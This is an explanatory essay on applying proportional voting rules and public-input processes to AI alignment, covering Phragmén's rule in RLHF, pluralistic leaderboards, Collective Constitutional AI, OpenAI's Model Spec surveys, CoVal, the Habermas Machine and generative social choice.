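Suppose that on each of 100 prompts, the same 60 raters want a blunt answer and the other 40 want a gentle one. If a developer settles each prompt by majority vote, the majority gets its way on all 100. If the developer instead draws one rater at random to decide each prompt, the minority gets its way on about 40, but it could easily end up with 31 or 49. A developer who keeps count of past decisions can give the minority exactly 40 without a lottery. As with Anscombe's paradox, someone who looks at one prompt at a time would not notice the difference between these methods.

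### Keeping count

In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters models a series of decisions as rounds. In each round, every voter approves one or more of that round's options, and a rule picks exactly one winner. A voter's satisfaction is the number of rounds in which they approved the winner.

One suitable rule dates from 1894, when Edvard Phragmén proposed it for elections to the Swedish parliament. Each decision creates one unit of load, which the rule divides among people who approve the winner. If $x_i$ is voter i's load so far, the rule works out for each option c

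$$s_c = \min_{S} \frac{1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i}{|S|}$$

where S can be any group of voters who approve c. This is the load that each member of S would have after c won. The option with the lowest $s_c$ wins, so people who have won little so far get priority.

In the example below, three raters want blunt answers and two want gentle ones, which is again a 60–40 split.

| Prompt | Load per supporter if blunt wins | Load per supporter if gentle wins | Winner |
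|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Blunt |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Gentle |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Blunt |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie, say blunt |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.00 | Gentle |

After five prompts everyone has a load of 1 and the pattern starts again, so 100 prompts split 60–40.

The rule can also select compromises, which a random draw of first choices can't. Suppose the fourth prompt has a third response that all five raters approve. Their loads so far add up to 3, so choosing this response would give each rater a load of (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8. That is lower than 1.00, so the rule selects the compromise.

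### Where developers could use it

One of three uses Peters suggests is merging the output of several language models by having them vote on each next token, a fragment of a word. A committee could draft a document this way, with one model representing each member. But a model with little weight may win the votes for the start of a sentence and then lose the rest. And if a model instructed to add emojis loses hundreds of votes in a row, it may stop proposing them because they no longer fit the emoji-free text so far. The cost also rises at least in proportion to the number of models.

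For RLHF, Peters treats each prompt as a round. If 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, combining rankings separately for each prompt disfavors emojis every time. A proportional rule would favor them on about 40% of prompts.

Peters wonders whether training would preserve this proportion, and with a standard reward model it probably wouldn't. If the prompts don't show which of them were in the 40%, a Bradley–Terry model only learns that answers with emojis lose 60% of comparisons. With β = 10 and a starting model that uses emojis half the time, the trained policy would use them in under 2% of answers. Training the model to imitate the selected responses should keep the share much closer to 40%.

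The rule also requires each rater's opinion on every prompt, but real raters judge only a few. The remaining use, virtual democracy, deals with this by training a model of each voter and letting the models vote, but modeling individuals well takes a lot of data. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* had only 13 comparisons per person in the Moral Machine experiment, so it used models of 197 countries as voters, which left minorities within a country without a vote of their own.

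The same paper tested the rules on real ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, where people vote on many offices and yes/no measures at once. One proportional rule spread satisfaction more evenly than the method actually used, which elects whoever gets the most votes, and average satisfaction was almost the same. That is encouraging, because proportional rules can lower average satisfaction much more than this when two groups disagree about everything.

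### What a group can claim

Groups rarely agree on everything, so a guarantee has to specify how much agreement earns how many wins. A group agrees on a prompt if all its members approve at least one response in common. If a group has g of the n raters and agrees on t prompts, its claim is

$$\ell = \left\lfloor \frac{t\,g}{n} \right\rfloor$$

decisions, rounded down. For example, 25 of 100 raters who agree on 12 prompts can claim three. Theorists distinguish three guarantees:

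- Justified representation (JR): a group with a claim to at least one decision gets at least one winner that some member approves.
- Proportional justified representation (PJR): the group gets at least ℓ such winners, though different members may approve different ones.
- Extended justified representation (EJR): at least one member personally approves ℓ winners.

PJR can be satisfied even when every member of a group approves fewer winning responses than the group's share of decisions. Suppose two of four raters both approve response a on all eight prompts. One of them also approves b, and the other also approves c. As half the raters, they can claim four decisions. If b wins twice and c wins twice, the pair has its four winners, but each of them approved only two. PJR allows this outcome for the pair, while EJR rules it out.

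The more a rule knows in advance, the more it can guarantee.

| Rule | What it must know in advance | Groups that agree on every prompt | Groups that agree on some prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phragmén | Nothing | PJR | PJR |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of prompts | EJR | Not even JR |
| Proportional approval voting | All approvals on all prompts | EJR | EJR |

The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter the same budget and splits the price of each decision among its supporters. Proportional approval voting gives each voter one point for the first winning decision they approve, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on, then picks the list of decisions with the most points. Suppose groups of 60 and 40 voters disagree on every prompt, and the list gives them 60 and 40 wins. Switching one more prompt to the larger group would add 60 × 1/61 points (about 0.98) and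 remove 40 × 1/40 (exactly 1), so the list stays at 60–40.

Finding the best list is computationally hard, but a faster version that improves the list one decision at a time has the same guarantees. A developer building a training set can collect all the judgments before choosing any winners, so proportional approval voting is realistic in that case. A system that settles questions as they arrive would need something like Phragmén's rule.

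None of these rules is safe from strategic voting. A rater can gain by pretending not to approve a response that will win anyway, because this keeps their load low and gives them priority later. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* points out that no proportional rule in this setting can prevent every such manipulation.

### When raters give rankings

Raters who rank responses don't say which ones they would accept. Someone's second choice may be almost as good as their first or much worse. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) therefore require a guarantee to hold wherever one draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Their results for proportional justified representation (PJR) depend on how much that line can vary.

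| How many top responses count as acceptable | Groups that agree on every prompt | Groups that agree on some prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same number for everyone on every prompt | Possible if the rule knows the number of prompts | Possible only if the rule has all rankings in advance |
| The same number for everyone, but it can change between prompts | Possible if the rule knows the number of prompts | Not always possible |
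| A separate number for each rater on each prompt | Not always possible | Not always possible |

With three or more responses, no rule can always satisfy EJR, even in its mildest form. Two raters are enough to prove this. Suppose that on every prompt, one ranks blunt ≻ balanced ≻ gentle and the other ranks gentle ≻ balanced ≻ blunt. If only first choices are acceptable, each rater can claim half the decisions because each is half the electorate, so blunt and gentle must both win sometimes. If the top two choices are acceptable, both raters approve balanced every time, so together they can claim every decision, and one of them must approve every winner. Neither rater approves both blunt and gentle, so no rule can meet both requirements.

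Taking turns is right if the balanced answer is nearly as bad as losing, and always compromising is right if it is nearly as good as winning, but rankings don't show which is the case.

A weaker guarantee, proportionality for solid coalitions, protects people who all rank the same set of responses above everything else. A rule can satisfy this guarantee for groups that do so on every prompt, without any information about the future. When responses differ along a single dimension, such as bluntness, a rule given only the number of prompts can satisfy PJR for groups that agree on every prompt. This holds even if each rater places the responses along a separate line.

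When exact guarantees fail, letting raters take turns works surprisingly well. Hazon and colleagues consider a fixed order in which each rater in turn picks their first choice. If n raters go through q full cycles and s more prompts, no group falls short of its PJR claim by more than

$$\left\lfloor \frac{s\,(n-s)}{n} \right\rfloor$$

decisions, even with a separate line for each rater on each prompt. With 100 raters and 150 prompts the limit is 25, because the 50 raters who choose only once might all belong to the same group. They could claim 75 decisions and would pick 50. The limit never exceeds a quarter of the number of raters, so it matters little over thousands of prompts. No rule can promise less, even with all rankings in advance. However, taking turns never selects a compromise that nobody ranks first, and this guarantee doesn't penalize that.

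### Compressing many rankings into a few

A system can also represent several groups at once by keeping more than one reward model. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, treat this as a problem of replacing n people's rankings with k rankings that represent them. Each of the k stands for n/k people. They propose three requirements, each of which gives t of the k rankings to any pattern found in at least t × n/k of the originals:

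- Positional proportionality covers how often a response appears among the top one, top two and so on.
- Pairwise proportionality covers how often one response ranks above another.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions covers how often the same set of responses fills the top places.

For the comic sketch, 55 raters rank the full version first, and 45 rank it last. With k = 2, each ranking stands for 50 people, so all three requirements allow both to be copies of the majority's ranking, leaving none for the 45. With k = 3, each group must get at least one ranking. With k = 20, the majority must get exactly 11 and the minority 9. A small set of reward models can therefore leave out a large minority and still count as proportional.

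A set of rankings can also meet one requirement and fail another. Suppose two people rank three responses x ≻ y ≻ z, one ranks them y ≻ z ≻ x, and one ranks them z ≻ x ≻ y. Together, the two rankings x ≻ z ≻ y and z ≻ y ≻ x give each response the positions it is due. But both place z above y, although three of the four people prefer y to z.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of k rankings can always satisfy positional proportionality, and that one can always satisfy proportionality for solid coalitions. They also give efficient methods for finding these rankings. Pairwise proportionality is not always possible when k is at least 2 and n is at least k + 2, but it is when people's preferences run along one dimension. If the k rankings must come from actual people, all three can fail.

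The guarantee for pairwise calibrated ensembles covers the average across pairs, not every pair, so the negative result doesn't contradict it. An average guarantee is probably good enough for training a system, unless the errors fall on pairs that matter a lot to one group.

### Places at the top of a leaderboard

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how the Bradley–Terry ranking of LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, can fail a large minority. Suppose 60% of users rank six models from a down to f, and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The leaderboard's top three are then a, b and c, the models the 40% like least. Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population that would produce identical votes, but in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c.

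The proposed remedy is local stability, which requires that, for every k, at most 1/k of users prefer any given model outside the top k to all the models in it. In the example, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. The top three fail because 40% is more than a third, while the top two pass because it is less than half. Longer lists protect smaller groups, but a group large enough to deserve several places may still get only one.

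Haghtalab and colleagues give a method that provably comes within a constant factor of about 16 of local stability for one committee of models. Their method for a full ranking raises the factor to about 64, so up to about 64/k of users could prefer some model excluded from the top k. This bound rules nothing out unless k is above 64, and hardly anyone tries that many models.

The methods did much better in simulation. The team took the 20 top models from LMArena's data and simulated users whose preferences clustered around the rankings for 20 types of prompt. When users within each cluster were very similar, the standard leaderboard violated stability for the top four and top five models, while both new methods stayed stable for a top group of any size. The clusters reflect what people use models for, so the test doesn't show how well the methods would handle differences in values. The methods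 also can't run on votes already collected, because LMArena would have to choose which models each user compares based on that user's earlier votes.

### Several answers to one request

A system can also show the user k responses to pick from. In this setting, Cai and Zheng's game with k + 1 players guarantees that the best of the k responses matches or beats any single rival with probability at least k/(k + 1). The proof uses symmetry. All k + 1 players draw from the same policy, so each player's response beats all the others with probability at most 1/(k + 1). At equilibrium, no other response could do better against the remaining k, so the same limit applies to any rival.

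For two responses, the equilibrium is easy to calculate. If a share s of users prefers blunt answers and p is how often the policy gives one, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/k}$$

For the 60–40 split, this gives the following results.

| Responses shown | Policy gives a blunt one | The 60 see a blunt one at least once | The 40 see a gentle one at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
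| 2 | 55% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 53% | 90% | 85% |
| 5 | 52% | 97% | 96% |

These figures are well above the general guarantee, which must hold for populations with many different tastes. With two independent draws, though, the user sees two responses of the same kind about half the time, whereas a system that deliberately showed one of each would satisfy everybody. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because standard models produce one answer at a time, and training a model to choose whole sets is much harder.

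A policy should be trained for the same number of responses as it will show. If it is trained for k responses but shows fewer, j, it can guarantee only j/(k + 1). For example, a policy trained for three responses that shows one can guarantee only a quarter, while Nash learning guarantees a half for a single answer. Showing more than k responses doesn't raise the guarantee. Training is also less well understood than for the two-player game, because nobody has a general proof that self-play reaches equilibrium with three or more players.

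Reading several answers takes effort too. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) notes that picking the best response from a pool becomes impractical as the pool grows, and has users compare two responses at a time instead. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small model could predict the user's choice. The user would then see only one answer, which is convenient but loses the main benefit of a slate, exposure to views they wouldn't have picked. The survey by Halpern and colleagues warns that personalizing to each user can narrow the information they get and reinforce what they already believe.

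### What cannot be shared out

Sharing out decisions works best for questions of similar importance. Suppose ten of the 100 prompts concern religion, and the 40 care five times as much about each of those as about any other. Their stakes then total 140. If their 40 wins include the ten religious prompts, they get 80 of the 140, otherwise only 40. The 60 win 60 prompts either way. A rule that uses only approvals can't distinguish these outcomes. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* suggests weighting issues or letting voters state how much they care, but raters would then have a reason to exaggerate.

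Losing disputes about taste shouldn't give a group more say over facts. Under Phragmén's rule, however, a group that has lost many disputes about tone gets priority on the next prompt, even if that prompt asks for the boiling point of a chemical and the group prefers a wrong answer. Peters raises this problem for RLHF, where raters' judgments mix factual quality with taste. A developer would have to separate the two before counting wins, but many prompts involve both.

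A group may also win decisions on prompts its members rarely use. If the 40 mostly ask about parenting and the 60 mostly ask about software, letting the 40 decide 40 software prompts does little for them and annoys the 60. Dividing decisions proportionally within each subject would help, but each group's share would then be smaller, and more shares would round down to zero.

Sharing out decisions can also make an assistant inconsistent. Someone who uses one to edit a book needs the same tone in every chapter, not gentle criticism in only two chapters out of five. Many decisions depend on one another in this way, but the rules above treat each one separately.

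Some rules must be the same every time. A proportional policy on poison instructions would let a persistent user get them, even if the assistant kept count of past decisions. Showing several responses is worse, since one harmful response is enough. Other rules must be consistent because people need to know them in advance. If an assistant might report users to the police, users need to know when it will, and they couldn't predict this under a policy of reporting in two cases out of five.

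A developer could still compensate the people who lose a vote on such a rule by giving them more say on other decisions. Phragmén's rule does this automatically, because losing adds nothing to their load. That seems fair when the losers care roughly as much about the later decisions as about the one they lost. But people who think a safety rule will lead to deaths are unlikely to accept more say over the AI's tone as compensation.

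## Public input on written principles and group statements

Developers usually write down the rules that a system must always follow, so they can ask the public about those rules instead of about single responses. One vote on whether an assistant should be respectful could affect millions of answers. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a written set of principles is itself produced by aggregating preferences, and that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

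### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write the principles for a language model. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI model uses a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", to choose between two responses. Its choices replace those of raters. Developers call the list of principles a constitution.

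*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 1,002 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region. The team left out people who had never read about generative AI or talked about it with friends or family. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the team cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries.

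One statement, "The AI should report illegal activity", was removed with others because the model had no way to report anything. That decision would be harder to defend for today's AI agents, which can send messages, and it meant participants couldn't vote on a contested question.

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. The team scored each statement by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' levels of support:

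$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The team took statements from the top of the list until it had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cut-off, which nobody had fixed in advance, was 0.723. The team then merged similar statements, which left 75 principles. Sana and colleagues later gave these same principles to their AI judge.

The table shows how the rule treats some invented statements. The larger group made up about 65% of participants and the smaller about 35%. (The published group sizes add up to slightly more than the number of participants, so these shares are approximate.)

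| Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Support overall | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.30 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 100% | 70% | 90% | 0.70 | No |
| 73% | 100% | 82% | 0.73 | Yes |

The process is closer to giving each opinion group a veto, whatever its size, than to majority rule. A statement with 90% support can lose to one with 82%, and no statement with much less than 82% is accepted. The law article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority".

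The veto protects only the groups that Polis finds. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of the public, and all its members fall in the smaller of two groups, where they are one in seven. If they all reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the score is still 0.86. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups but 0.66 if there are four, and the lower score would exclude it.

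Two of the statements that failed for lack of support across groups were opposites. One would have the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. One of them might have won under simple majority rule, but both were left out, so the constitution doesn't settle the question.

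### How the trained model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. In a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which the public constitution mentions.

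People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. The models' harmlessness scores differed by 22 Elo points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of the time. This difference was barely significant, and it is unclear from the paper's labels which model scored higher.

The most important result for representativeness came from a test that compares a model's answers to opinion poll questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public model matched every political group slightly less well than the other model, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, and that it probably did so because so many of its principles call for objectivity and balance. Participants agreed that an AI should be impartial, but a model trained to be impartial may match their own opinions less well.

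That is not necessarily a failure, because someone can hold strong political views and still want an assistant that stays out of politics. But a representative process for choosing principles does not guarantee a model whose answers represent people's opinions.

Agreement on a principle can also hide disagreement about how to apply it. One of the 75 principles is to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. Most people who voted for the principle probably weren't thinking of users who want to be frightened. This is a single example, and the researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour before they vote.

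### OpenAI's surveys on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead. Its Model Spec is a long public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people in early 2025, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a larger effort that August.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, all of them able to read English and a third of them in the United States. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. They did not vote on the Spec itself. An AI model ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy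 theories.

An average agreement of 80% could mean that everyone disagrees with the Spec on one comparison in five, or that a fifth of people disagree with it on everything. The second case would be much more worrying.

OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher could pick up subtler points, such as how participants wanted a model to treat hints of suicidal intent, but this second method doesn't scale to many more people.

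OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy and practical limits, and used no vote or threshold to decide which passed. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

According to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary, one change OpenAI adopted clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a mass scale. A large share wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025)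 gives the same account and notes that OpenAI made the final decision.

OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content seems reasonable, because participants judged single responses and had no reason to think about what would happen if millions of people used the feature, and because the voters it targeted would bear much of the harm. But OpenAI consulted the public without giving it the decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes and that a broad group of internal stakeholders approves them. Public input is one of several sources of ideas.

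### Recording the reasons for a preference

In a January 2026 follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published the criteria the same participants had used to judge responses. For each prompt, people rated six possible criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

CoVal comes in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. CoVal-core keeps at most four criteria per prompt, chosen because they have high average ratings and don't conflict with one another. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

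For the question of whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the full list includes one criterion that the answer should give arguments on both sides and another that it should take a clear, one-sided stance. The core list includes a criterion for pros and cons but none for a clear stance.

Dropping conflicts does not always produce neutral criteria. In one prompt, a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core list includes criteria that the model should avoid personal opinions and also that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would reject that affirmation. Its inclusion shows that it was popular in this sample, not that people with opposing beliefs had accepted it.

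When Hitzig and colleagues score a response against the full list, each criterion that it meets contributes

$$\text{average rating} \times \sqrt[4]{\text{number of people who rated it}}$$

before a final rescaling. The fourth root keeps widely rated criteria from swamping the rest. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 10, and so does one that a single person wrote and rated at 10. But if eight people rate a criterion at +10 and eight at −10, it contributes nothing, exactly as if all 16 were indifferent. The most divisive criteria can therefore have the least effect on the score.

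In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 prompts, participants preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, so they predicted the crowd's preferences better than individuals' preferences. All the responses in this test were versions of the one the crowd had liked best before, so the test provides little evidence about people who had preferred something different. Hitzig and colleagues recommend using the data to find out which criteria divide people, and reporting results under different weightings instead of producing one definitive ranking.

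### The Habermas Machine

Language models can also draft the text that people vote on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, trained an AI mediator at Google DeepMind to write statements on political questions for small groups in Britain. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate agreement comes from free and equal discussion. It works as follows:

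1. Each member of the group privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the winning statement goes to the group.
5. Members write criticisms of it.
6. The system drafts and ranks revised statements in the same way, using the criticisms as well as the original opinions.

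The voting rule in step 4 is the Schulze method. If one draft beats every other draft by majority, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares the strongest chains of wins that connect each pair of drafts.

This step applies majority rule to simulated voters, so it gives a minority no special protection. In a group of five, if three members are predicted to like a draft best, it wins even if the other two like it least. Any concession to those two has to come from the drafting and the criticism.

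More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views tended to move closer together. By comparing numerical representations of the texts, the researchers found that successful statements followed the majority's position while including points from dissenters. They got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

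Including dissent in a statement is different from giving dissenters influence over a decision. Suppose three people want voting to be compulsory and two don't. A good group statement might support compulsory voting but add that fines should be low and blank ballots allowed. The two have improved the policy, but voting is still compulsory.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) describes a method that builds a group statement a fragment at a time, searching for wording that raises the satisfaction of the least satisfied member. In tests, it served that member better than the Habermas Machine did. But language models simulated the members, so the tests do not show that real dissenters would be happier. The objections to maximin training also apply here, since one member who is hard to please can determine the wording.

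### A set of statements that covers everyone

A single statement can't fully express two opposing views, so *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the population. With 100 people and five statements, each represents 20.

The number of possible statements is practically unlimited, so nobody can put them all on a ballot. The method uses a language model to answer two queries:

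- The discriminative query asks how much a given person would agree with a given statement, based on what that person has written.
- The generative query asks for a new statement that a given number of people in a group would all like as much as possible.

To choose k statements for n people, the program requests the statement that does best for a group of n/k people, measured by the satisfaction of the group's least satisfied member. It assigns that statement to the n/k people who like it most, then repeats the process with everyone else.

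If the language model answers both queries perfectly, the result satisfies balanced justified representation, a relative of the guarantees for sharing out decisions. It rules out any group S of at least n/k people for whom some other statement α reaches a level of satisfaction θ that none of them gets from their assigned statement:

$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta > u_i(\text{assigned statement}) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

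To prove this, suppose such a group existed. In the round when the program first set aside a member of the group, the whole group was still available, so α would have given at least n/k people a satisfaction of θ or more. The program chose the best statement by that standard, so everyone it set aside in that round, including the group member, got at least θ, which is a contradiction.

In a pilot survey on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by a list of five statements. This measures whether people recognise their opinion in a list, and getting 93% of them to accept one policy would be much harder.

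Short lists are also only roughly proportional. In the comic-sketch example, five statements represent 100 raters, so each covers 20. Two statements cover 40 of the 55 who want the full sketch, leaving 15. Two more cover 40 of the 45 who want the gentler version, leaving five. Those 20 people share the last statement, which supports the gentler version because the 15 mind that less than the five mind the full sketch. So three of the five statements support the version that 45% like best. The guarantee would also have allowed three statements for the full sketch and two for the gentler version.

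In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) removed two unrealistic assumptions. Their guarantees hold approximately when the language model's answers are only approximately right. They also limit the total length of the statements instead of the number, so longer statements need more supporters. They tested the method with GPT-4o on opinions about improving a city and on reviews of medicines.

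### What counts as success

These processes would respond very differently to a sharply divided public, such as one where 60% of people hold one position and 40% hold the opposite.

| Process | What it aims for | What happens to the 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | High support in every opinion group | Neither side's position gets in, if Polis separates the two sides |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | A Spec closer to participants' shared preferences | Staff decide |
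| CoVal-core | High average ratings without conflicts | The majority's criterion scores higher, though less divisive ones may replace both |
| Habermas Machine | The draft that wins a majority vote | The statement may include some of their points |
| Generative social choice | Coverage in proportion to numbers | They get about two statements out of five |

Only the last process gives the minority a share proportional to its size, and it does so by not making a decision. A developer would still have to combine the five statements to train a system on them.

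*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Collective Constitutional AI offers no formal guarantees and suggests treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, for which proportional rules already exist. A constitution of ten principles could then have six from the majority and four from the minority. But if training picks a principle at random for each comparison, the majority's side will win about 60% of comparisons on disputed questions. Standard training can then make the model side with the majority almost every time, even though the principles were chosen proportionally.

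### Does deliberation remove the conflict?

Some advocates hope that participants in a good process will agree, so that nobody needs to choose between majority rule and representativeness. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides". On the typical statement in their study, the shares of people who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points.

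This is weak evidence about deliberation because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them. The votes show that people already agreed on many general principles.

General principles often leave difficult cases open. Under the public constitution, the model should prefer the response that is "most respectful" and also the one that is "most creative". All 100 comic-sketch raters could vote for both principles, but the 55 would still call the full sketch more creative, and the 45 would call the gentler one more respectful. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, so its training settles the dispute even when the public has agreed on the wording.

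The Habermas Machine provides better evidence, because its participants responded to a shared text and changed their minds. Discussion can also produce a compromise that nobody had thought of, such as the full sketch without its two harshest lines, and that may settle some disputes.

Discussion can bring people's views closer together without producing agreement. If it turned a 55–45 split into 65–35, the case for the majority's choice would be stronger, but 35% would still object. Most people who use an AI system have not taken part in any discussion about it. A few hundred participants may reach an agreement that millions of users would reject, and those users have no reason to feel bound by it.

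When the written rules include only principles that everyone accepts, the developer's other training data and the model's tendencies determine how the assistant handles contested questions. A user can still ask whether the common good should come before individual liberty, and the assistant has to answer, refuse or change the subject, each of which will suit some people better than others. Deliberation can reduce the number of disputed questions, but it doesn't provide a rule for those that remain.

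### Testing a deployed system as a voting rule

Most of these projects evaluate the process or the document it produces. Bachmann and colleagues propose evaluating the finished system, whatever method produced it. They describe it as a function

$$f(X, P_1, \ldots, P_n) = Y$$

where X is a request, each P is what one person or organisation wants from the system, and Y is the response. For any fixed request, this is a voting rule that chooses a response from people's preferences. An auditor can then check it against the standards that theorists apply to elections:

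- Majority criterion: the system doesn't give a response if a majority prefers another one that it could have given.
- Unanimity: the same, but only when everyone prefers the other response.
- Participation: nobody gets a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent.

No language model will always meet such conditions, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often it violates them. The table shows two of their measures for the comic-sketch raters.

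| What the system does | Violates the majority criterion | Violates unanimity | The 45 get their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the full sketch | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gives the full sketch 55% of the time, the gentler one 45% | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| Always gives the gentler version | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always refuses | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The refusal does badly on every measure, though a cautious developer might have considered it the neutral choice. Among the other three options, the majority criterion favors majority rule. By that criterion, the proportional system fails 45% of the time, even though it is working as its designers intended. Bachmann and colleagues also discuss group fairness over time, by which a group with 45% of the population should be able to influence at least 45% of decisions. An auditor who reported only one of these measures would be favoring one system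 over the others.

Some violations are also unavoidable. In the example about leaving a job, whichever response the system gives, a majority prefers another, so every system violates the criterion. A fair report would compare a system with the best achievable score, not with zero.

To find a violation, the auditor needs a better response to compare with the system's own. The auditor can sample alternatives from the system, but if the system produces the majority's favourite only 1% of the time, 50 draws will miss it about 60% of the time. A system that almost always refuses could pass because the auditor would see almost nothing but refusals. Bachmann and colleagues therefore also suggest letting the people affected propose alternatives.

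Their more practical test compares the response a system gives when it takes people's preferences into account with the one it gives when it ignores them. If a majority prefers the second, public input has made the response worse. The test needs only two responses per request, but it is easy to pass. A system that went from refusing to giving the gentler sketch would pass, even though 55% of raters prefer the full one.

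Bachmann and colleagues report no measurements yet. The main obstacle is that an auditor needs to know what people think of responses they have never seen. The auditor could predict this with a reward model, but if the model misjudges minorities, the audit would miss the failures it is meant to find. It would be safer to have people rank the system's answer alongside several alternatives, as OpenAI's participants did with four responses at a time, and to record who ranked what. These rankings would also show how often the system goes against a majority and whether the same people lose each time.
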